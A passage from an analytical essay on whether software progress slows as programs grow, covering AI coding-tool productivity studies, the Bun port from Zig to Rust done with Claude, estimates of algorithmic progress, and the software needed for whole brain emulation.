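The 180 per cent figure that people usually quote from this study is the total rise in commits. It is a sum of separate effects, and the autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted that tool in 2022, while the agent users adopted theirs in 2025. Some of the rise may reflect people trying new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI, made 23 per cent more commits in the long run.

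Even so, the decline from the top of the table to the bottom is too steep to be due to chance. Before releasing a program, people have to decide what it should do, check that its parts work together, test it and write the documentation. AI that only writes code does not reduce this other work and may increase it.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model to the autocomplete column. In their best fit, if a stage receives *x* times as much work from the stage before and people put in the same effort as previously, its output is multiplied by

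(0.75*x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines. From this, the formula predicts that they would change 1.54 times as many files; the measured figure was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 9 per cent more releases, compared with the 10 per cent measured. However large *x* becomes, the formula gives at most 1.59 times as many files after the first stage and less than 10 per cent more releases after all five. So if the model is right, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases hardly more than autocomplete did.

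The model's logic resembles Brooks's calculation of how much programmers can gain by removing accidental work, but it also assumes that more code cannot easily make up for less testing. The model is very stylised and is not presented as the real production function of software.

It also fails for the newer tools. Given the 741 per cent rise in lines from interactive agents, it predicts about 9 per cent more releases, but developers published 20 per cent more. This is probably because agents also do some of the later work, such as running tests and preparing pull requests. The limit applies to a tool that only writes code, and it rises as AI takes over more of the stages.

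Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store where they could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79 to 86 per cent.

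This is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it might seem. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, and twice as many good apps would not give them more time. Developers may also be publishing apps that were not worth making when each took a month. In both cases, the limit is what users want or notice, which does not constrain a research project that needs one enormous program for its own purposes. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which never reaches an app store.

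The growth in releases is more relevant, and 30 per cent in about four years is slow. That is roughly 7 per cent a year, below the 12 per cent of Yannis's law, though it counts only AI's contribution. Measured in lines of code, AI exceeded Brooks's tenfold mark within four years, but he would presumably have given this little weight, since he thought writing code was the easier part.

Future productivity growth depends on whether these gains come from practice or from better AI. A study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more the longer they had used the tools, but it could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. After an initial spike, these users' gain stayed roughly level for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November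 2025. If that pattern is general, programmers' productivity now depends partly on how fast AI improves, and the past forty years are a poor guide to future gains.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is the strongest single example against the inverse Moore's law. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, not counting comments. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and leaks where somebody had released it twice or not at all. The Rust language rejects most such mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they could fix nothing else, and he had assumed it would never happen.

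In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result. But Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found that unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code.

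The order of work explains much of the result. Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. He tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the first copy's reasoning. At first the code didn't compile, and the copies divided up about 16,000 compiler errors. The worst came from circular dependencies between parts of the program. The copies then ran Bun's tests and fixed failures until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

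This was far easier than writing a new program of the same size, because nobody had to decide what Bun should do. The old code was a complete specification, down to its oddities. The tests were just as important. They made more than a million checks, and they worked on the Rust version without changes because earlier programmers had written them in TypeScript. COCOMO II's average formula gives 246 person-years for a new program of 535,496 lines, while Sumner allowed three for a translation by hand. Bun probably took much less than 246, given how it began. Even if it took a tenth of that, or about 25 person-years, translating it by hand would have been only about an eighth of the work.

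The saving in money was also smaller than the saving in time. At Anthropic's public prices, the job would have cost about $165,000. Three engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would have cost $600,000, so the cost fell to a little over a quarter of that, while the calendar time fell about thirtyfold.

By July the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, but Rust's compiler removes the corresponding check from the published version, along with any instruction inside it. As a result, the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users, which is a good example of what Lanier meant by brittleness. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

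The port does weaken Lanier's point about legacy code. The choice of language for a large program used to be nearly permanent, and Sumner calls it a one-way decision "until very recently". Belady and Lehman expected every large system to reach an age at which rewriting it was cheaper than repairing it. If a rewrite takes days, systems can reach that point much earlier. But a port must still preserve whatever outside users and other software rely on. A version of Excel translated in the same way would have to accept 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, to pass its tests.

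### How much code AI writes, and how good it is

Estimates of the share of code that AI writes vary widely. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written by April 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

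The share of code that machines write is a bad measure of productivity. Compilers have written practically all machine code for decades. Suppose a programmer spends 30 per cent of her week writing code, and AI takes over four fifths of that work without adding any time for checking. She saves 24 per cent of her time, so she can do 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 times, as much as before.

If the AI's code is worse, a programmer may later lose some of the time it saved. GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring code, examined 211 million changed lines of code for its report *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025). The share that programmers had copied and pasted rose from about 8 per cent in 2021 to 12 per cent in 2024. The share they had moved, which usually means tidying code for reuse, fell from about 25 to under 10 per cent. Duplication makes later changes harder. If a shop's program calculates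 tax in five places, a new tax rule requires five changes, and missing one causes a bug. But GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, and its data end before agents became common.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters added far more code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic checking tools rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both remained higher. These increases were statistically associated with slower work afterwards, a small-scale example of how progress slows as programs grow. However, the projects mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the later company study found a gain that kept growing for at least nine months.

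The extra work may also fall on people other than those who save time. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found that after the introduction of GitHub's AI tool Copilot, less experienced contributors to open-source projects produced more, while core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own. If only a few people understand a large program, the loss of their time outweighs the value of the added code.

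The most direct test of whether AI makes code harder to maintain is more reassuring. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026), programmers added a feature to a small web application, some with AI and some without. Different programmers then extended the resulting code without AI, not knowing whether AI had been used to write it. There was no significant difference in how long they took or in the quality of what they wrote. The experiment was large for its kind, with 151 participants, most of them professionals. But it covered only one round of changes to a small program, and the damage that critics fear would build up over many rounds in a large one.

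These studies give no good reason to think that AI-written code is unmaintainable, but no one has followed a large, mostly AI-written program for long enough to know. Duplicated code may also matter less in future, because an agent changing a tax calculation can search the whole program for other copies that a person would easily forget.

### Faster writing or a lower cost of size

AI can weaken the argument in two ways. It can reduce the effort of all programming by the same factor, which bears on premise 3 and lowers the coefficient 2.94 in the COCOMO II formula. It can also reduce effort by a larger factor for large programs than for small ones, which bears on premise 2 and lowers the exponent E.

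The team of 50 from the previous section shows the difference. Repairs kept its program below 5 million lines, and its yearly additions halved every 14 years. If an AI tripled the speed of writing but did nothing for repairs, the ceiling would still be 5 million lines. The team would approach it three times as fast, and its additions would halve in less than five years, which would look like a boom followed by a slump. If the AI also made repairs three times as fast, the ceiling would rise to 15 million lines and the additions would again take 14 years to halve.

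A little evidence comes from a study that compared repositories (separate stores of code) that a company had created since 2022 with older ones, including a core program dating from 2012. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in the newer repositories and by 12 per cent in the older ones, though the second figure might be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI slightly reduced the effort needed to work on old code, but increased it by about 28 per cent relative to the effort needed to work on new code. This suggests that AI would raise E, not lower it. However, the newer repositories also used more modern languages, and older repositories are not necessarily larger.

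METR's second experiment is weak evidence for the opposite. The ten returning developers, who had come from mature projects, saved more time with AI than the newcomers, many of whom worked on smaller, younger projects. With only ten returning developers and wide confidence intervals, the difference could easily be due to chance or to which developers agreed to return.

Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would compare the same program at different sizes. Researchers could take a company's main program as it was at 500,000 lines and as it is at 5 million, choose similar changes to make in each, and assign programmers at random to work with or without AI. The program would have to be private, since the models have probably seen the later history of any famous public one. If AI reduces the extra work that comes with size, it should save a larger share of the time in the 5-million-line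 version. The researchers would also have to count time spent on review and on repairs over the following year, because the extra work at He's company went there.

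## Whether better algorithms arrive more slowly

A better method can make up for a shortage of both programmers and hardware. Searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by starting at the top may take a million comparisons. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating this takes at most 20. If researchers keep finding improvements like that, premise 3 could fail even if programmers never became more productive.

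Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed result, such as the solution to a planning problem or a certain score on a test, and tracking how much computation the best available method needs to reach it. This measure excludes gains from faster chips and most of the 53,000-fold speed-up in the matrix example, where every version did the same arithmetic.

How much a better algorithm helps often depends on the size of the problem. Checking every name in a sorted list takes about 50,000 times as many steps as repeatedly halving the list when there are a million names, and about 33 million times as many when there are a billion.

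### Planning problems and textbook algorithms

Optimists often cite linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way for a factory to meet its orders. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell linear programming software, reported that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made such software 3,300 times faster and better computers made it another 1,600 times faster. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He credited computers with a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms with 43,000.

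Progress has been much slower since. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and three colleagues, 2022) reports that algorithms for linear programming became about nine times faster, while computers became 20 times faster. The gain from algorithms was about 12 per cent a year, compared with 66 per cent in Bixby's figures. Algorithms for harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aeroplanes an airline sends, improved about 50-fold, or 23 per cent a year.

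Algorithmic progress seems to have slowed in the optimists' favourite field, although the two tests used different problems. Koch and his colleagues also warned that their averages considerably understate the gains, because the old programs could not solve many of today's problems in any reasonable time, so the averages could not include a speed-up for them.

Computers also improved more slowly in the second period, by 17 per cent a year instead of 59, and the two slowdowns may be connected. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at areas including chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulation, and found that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that people may always have plenty of decent ideas but cannot explore most of them until computers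 are fast enough. If so, slower hardware progress also slows algorithmic progress.

A handful of fields may not be typical. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas algorithms had improved far more than processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, note that the council's evidence came only from programs for linear problems. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem exactly. They counted a new method as an improvement if its worst-case work grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

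| Size of the problem | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 1 million items | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 billion items | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. Most of those gains came from replacing a method that takes exponential time with one whose running time grows much more slowly. For example, the obvious way to arrange a search tree so that lookups are as quick as possible takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes time proportional to the square of the number of items. In the same year two other researchers found one for a special case that takes time nearly proportional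 to the number of items. Nobody has found a faster exact method since.

The yearly averages are misleading because a family of algorithms typically stays the same for decades apart from one or two large jumps. Search trees, for example, stopped improving after 1971, but there was little reason to want further improvement.

Sherry and Thompson found a slowdown across their whole collection of algorithm families. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may be gone, that researchers may have moved to approximate methods, or that some algorithms were already as good as possible. These explanations have different consequences for the inverse Moore's law. If the easy discoveries are gone, that partly supports the critics. But if an algorithm is already as good as possible,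 users may have little left to gain. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method of sorting *n* items by comparing them can do fundamentally better than *n* log *n* steps, and just reading the list takes *n*.

The move to approximate methods also makes the record of progress look worse than it is. Sherry and Thompson counted only exact solutions and worst cases, but a delivery company would accept a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest one. Their study also excludes machine learning, which produces approximate answers almost by definition.

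### What it takes to train a language model

In machine learning, the usual measure is the computation needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites later estimates of a halving every 9 months for image recognition and every 8.4 months for language models between 2012 and 2023. The confidence intervals are wide, at 4 to 25 months and 4.5 to 14.3 months respectively.

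More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

where *b* represents the quality of the software and *k* is how much capability rises with computation. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

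This result is very sensitive to *k*, which they estimated from just three families of four models each. If *k* were half as large, the same rise in *b* would imply a factor of 34 a year instead of 6. Their full range ran from 1, which means no progress, to 50. When they looked only at the models with the best software for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

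MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, the analysis fitted a trend line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them. Between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

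These rates measure how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training computation. By this measure, that looks like a 33-fold improvement in software, but it was possible only because somebody had already trained BERT. Distillation helps much less in building the world's most capable model, because there is no better model to copy.

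Fitting a trend to a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that gain repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. But the two models came from different companies, and some companies have better methods than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' private techniques change the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. It estimates that improvements shared by all developers produced only a 7.5-fold gain, while computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

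### One invention at many scales

The most important challenge to the high figures comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation each model needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the benefits partly overlap.

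Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models. The main change of the period was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. As with the list of names, the saving grew with the size of the problem. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend and estimated a saving of 77 times at the scale of 2017's models and several hundred times at the scale of 2023's.

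For 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the early transformer, 3.7-fold from a better rule for dividing computation between network size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,400, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. For someone training a model with only 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

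The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger models, all with the same modern version of the transformer. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Researchers who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented a better algorithm for years.

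These experiments used very small networks, with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the results over about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out the training that developers now give models after the initial stage, including training to reason at length before answering.

Data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training recipes from different years with public data sets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both gave a 15-fold gain, or a factor of 1.57 a year, so these benefits overlapped as well. Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy tests, and they note that many recipe changes were valuable mainly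 because they kept training from breaking down in large models.

The estimates differ so much partly because they answer different questions:

| Source | What it estimates | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019 to 2025, with public recipes and data | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012 to 2023, at the scale of each year's models | 2.1 times |
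| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models of their time | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | A best guess that includes later stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Even when estimates of algorithmic progress agree, the agreement may be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply a halving every six to eight months. But two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, and the post attributes the fall in that cost mainly to distillation.

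None of this shows that algorithmic progress in AI has slowed, but the estimates are so uncertain that a moderate slowdown would be hard to detect. The rise in estimates since 2020 doesn't prove that progress has accelerated either, because the later estimates used different methods.

The dependence on scale gives critics a better argument. If most of the measured gain comes from using a few inventions on ever larger computers, it will shrink when the computers stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them, and capability eventually stops rising if computation does. If computation stopped growing, researchers would presumably look harder for methods that work well with a fixed amount of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent, but nobody knows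 how many such methods there are. Ho and colleagues estimated that better software would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with computation held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the leading models overall, but they assumed that the gains do not depend on scale.

### Progress that costs more each year

Moore's law shows that progress can keep its pace while requiring much more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports this as a fall in research productivity of about 6.8 per cent a year. The industry maintained the pace of doubling by hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of other industries and products.

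"Harder" here means that the same percentage gain takes more people. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this an odd standard. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did then. Both descriptions are correct, but the inverse Moore's law is a claim about pace, and the pace of chip improvement shows no decline over the period.

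Economists describe the relation between effort and progress with a model that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of software, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

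*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

If β is positive, every improvement in *A* reduces the growth rate unless *R* increases.

Suppose first that research effort stays constant. By the chain rule, *A*^β increases at the rate β · *A*^(β−1) · d*A*/d*t*, which equals β · *c* · *R*^λ. This is a constant, so *A*^β rises in a straight line. If *t* is the time since that line would have been at zero, then *A*^β = β · *c* · *R*^λ · *t*. Putting this into the formula for *g* leaves

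*g* = 1/(β*t*)

The growth rate therefore falls, and each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Efficiency still rises without limit, as *t*^(1/β). This is the same curve as for a fixed team working on a growing program, with β in place of the scale exponent E. If β is below 1, the yearly gains get larger in absolute terms.

Now suppose that research effort grows exponentially at a rate *n*. For *g* to be steady, *R*^λ must grow as fast as *A*^β, so λ*n* = β*g*, and

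*g* = (λ/β) · *n*

Efficiency growth tends towards this rate. If efficiency grows faster than this, *A*^β grows faster than *R*^λ and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. When effort grows exponentially, each doubling of the total effort to date brings *r* doublings of efficiency. If λ is 1, this is also true when effort is constant.

For example, let λ = 1 and β = 2, so that *r* is 0.5. If research effort doubles every two years, software efficiency doubles every four. After 20 years, a field has 1,024 times as many researchers and its software is 32 times as efficient. Ideas have become much harder to find, since each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, but efficiency still doubles every four years.

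If the field then stops hiring, the next doubling takes about 9 years, the one after that 35, and the third 139. The growth rate halves in less than three years. Lanier's description of software would fit this field quite well from then on, even though the slowdown began without any change in the software.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so *r* is about 5. This is a very high return, even though the same figures are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find.

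For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to an *r* of about 0.32. Output here is total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the model with random variation and got about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 if they assumed that more research does not slow progress down.

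But they could not show from these data that research effort affects productivity at all. Both had risen so steadily that the correlation between them was 0.974, so 67 years of data held about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would. The estimate of *r* is useful only to someone who already believes, reasonably, that research drives productivity.

It is also hard to decide what counts as effort. For a chess program, it might be the work of the few people who develop the best programs or of everyone who studies game-playing software. If the first group doubled every two years and the second every ten, the same progress in chess would give an *r* five times as high for the second group. For Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good records, the central estimate of *r* is about 0.8. Even there, progress was uneven, with a sudden jump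 in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

Estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes these estimates uncertain too. If research effort doubled every year, a yearly gain of 1.57 times would imply an *r* of about 0.65, a gain of 2.1 times would imply 1.1, and a gain of 10 times would imply 3.3. Epoch AI thinks that several published estimates are too low because they assume a gain of only 3 times a year. But those estimates also include gains that came from training larger models rather than from research, which makes them too high. It is not clear which error is larger.

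To establish premise 3, critics therefore have to show both that ideas are becoming harder to find and that research effort will grow too slowly to compensate. In a field with an *r* of 0.25 whose research effort grows by 5 per cent a year, efficiency takes about 55 years to double, which a critic could fairly call stagnation. With an *r* of 1 and effort that doubles every two years, algorithms keep up with Moore's law. However, a field that kept doubling its staff every two years would eventually run out of people, so progress at that pace has to slow eventually unless AI does more of the research.

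## Brain emulation: how much software would have to be written

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them. Most of a working copy would come from a scan, and premise 1 concerns only the part that people have to write. A copy could therefore be this large without being the kind of program that Lanier thought nobody could write.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report usually called the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they drew on a workshop with experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing.

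### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

The first step is to scan the brain. The Roadmap concentrates on a method in which technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and photograph every slice through an electron microscope. The consensus at the workshop was that the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide.

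Next, software has to interpret the images. It corrects distortions, fills in damaged areas, follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It must also estimate each neuron's type and each synapse's strength. Finally, a computer simulates the reconstructed brain, along with a body and surroundings for it to sense and control.

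None of these steps includes working out how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that to emulate a brain, people need to know only its low-level parts, how they connect, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They did not claim that researchers would need no understanding of the brain, since someone has to decide which details to scan and how to test the copy.

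Their definition of emulation can be put in a formula. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the brain at time *t* and *I* is its input from the senses, the computer repeatedly works out

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

An emulation has to use the brain's own rule *f*, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a mere simulation may use any rule that gives the right outputs. Programmers write this rule, but the starting state *x*(0), which includes all the connections, comes from the scan.

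### A short program and an enormous file

The rule can be very short. In a common model called *leaky integrate-and-fire*, each neuron has a voltage *v* that rises or falls when signals arrive and otherwise leaks back towards a resting level. At each time step of length Δ*t*, the computer replaces *v* with

*v* + (Δ*t*/τ)(*v*_rest − *v*) + incoming signals

where τ sets the speed of the leak. If *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. The computer then resets *v* and sends a signal to every neuron on the other side of a synapse. A programmer can write this in a page or two, and the same code would run a worm's 302 neurons or a person's 86 billion. Only the file of connections gets longer.

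For a human brain, the Roadmap puts that file at 10^15 connections of 8 bytes each, or 8,000 terabytes. At 40 bytes a line, source code of that size would be 200 trillion lines long, about five million times as long as the Linux kernel. But COCOMO II's formula does not apply to the file, because nobody has to type it, design it or make its parts work together. It is copied from a brain in which the parts already worked together.

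A practical emulator would need much more than two pages of code. It would have to divide the work among thousands of processors, handle many kinds of neuron and simulate a body. Other programs would have to control the microscopes and interpret the images. These are substantial projects, but people have built larger ones, and versions of most of them already exist. So if Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis is right, premise 1 fails for emulation. The premise could still hold if the brain's rules are so numerous and irregular that *f* itself is a gigantic program.

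### The hardware forecast and the cost of bloat

The Roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, and most workshop participants expected to need level 4, 5 or 6. At level 4, a *spiking network*, neurons fire much as in the formula above. Level 5, *electrophysiology*, divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks the electric currents in each. Level 6 adds chemical concentrations. The table gives the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom, writing in 2008, expected $1 million to buy a computer that could emulate a human brain in real time.

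| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year on the faster trend | Year on the slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The amount of processing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers. Both figures depend on Moore's law continuing. To be cautious, Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed that nobody would find better algorithms.

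The faster forecast was too optimistic from the start. It implies that $1 million bought 10^15 operations a second in 2008, but Roadrunner, the supercomputer it cites, cost about $100 million and reached that speed only that year. The slower forecast has been fairly accurate so far. For a project with $1 billion to spend, it brings the date for a spiking network forward to 2023. Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer officially to reach 10^18 operations a second in 2022. Chips designed for AI are cheaper for the same speed, but their arithmetic is less precise.

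Wasteful software would make little difference to these dates. A program that needs ten times as much computation as necessary would delay emulation by 3.7 to 6.4 years, and one that needs a hundred times as much would delay it by 7.4 to 12.8 years. The Roadmap assumes that a spiking network has 10^15 connections, with 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second. These multiply to 10^19 operations a second, but the table accidentally gives a tenth of that, so the slower forecast should perhaps be 2048 instead of 2042.

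Extreme inefficiency would matter more. The slowest matrix program in the MIT example took about 53,000 times as long as the fastest, and an emulator that inefficient would arrive 17 to 30 years late. But an emulator, like matrix multiplication, repeats a few short calculations, so specialists could recover most of the lost speed. A sponsor could also make up for a tenfold slowdown by spending $10 million instead of $1 million.

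Nothing suggests that the core of a scientific simulation slows down as Gates's law describes. If it did, it would become ten times slower every five years. Hardware on the slower trend would need 6.4 years to make up for that, so the date for brain emulation would keep receding.

The Roadmap also gives a reason to doubt premise 4, that faster hardware cannot replace missing software. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that models at finer levels of detail need less understanding and more computing. If researchers cannot find a simple rule for what the chemistry of a synapse does, they can try simulating the chemistry. Going from a spiking network to chemical concentrations multiplies the computation by 10^7, an increase that would take hardware 26 years to reach on the faster trend and 45 on the slower. Faster hardware can therefore replace some of the missing science, but not missing measurements,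 because a finer model also needs more data about the particular brain.

### Whether copying avoids the need to understand

Some supporters of emulation conclude that software is hardly an obstacle. Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* argues that uploading a brain is largely independent of "software performance", by which it means how well people can design a mind, not how fast their programs run. An engineer who builds an AI from scratch has to know how to make one, whereas a brain already exists and can be copied part by part. The essay calls this "blind replication" and says that progress depends on neurobiology. However, people who do not understand the copy cannot predict what will happen if they change it.

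The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), argues that this could work because the brain's main function is to process signals, and evolution made it do so robustly. The physical quantities that carry the signals should therefore be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals and ignore the rest.

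Optimists also compare emulation to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the language but not how the program works. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust shows that porting can be fast, but Sumner had complete documentation for both languages and a thorough set of tests. Neuroscientists have only a partial description of the brain's "language" and no list of what each part should do.

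A programmer whose company had sold Apple an emulator, which runs programs written for one kind of processor on another, argued online that emulating a brain would be far harder than it looks. Someone replied that processor emulators had become routine engineering, noting that Apple had changed processors twice and kept most old Mac programs running, and that Java programs run everywhere on what is in effect an emulator for an imaginary machine. The programmer answered that their own company had supplied one of Apple's two emulators, so they knew how hard it was, and that Java's designers had been free to specify their own machine.

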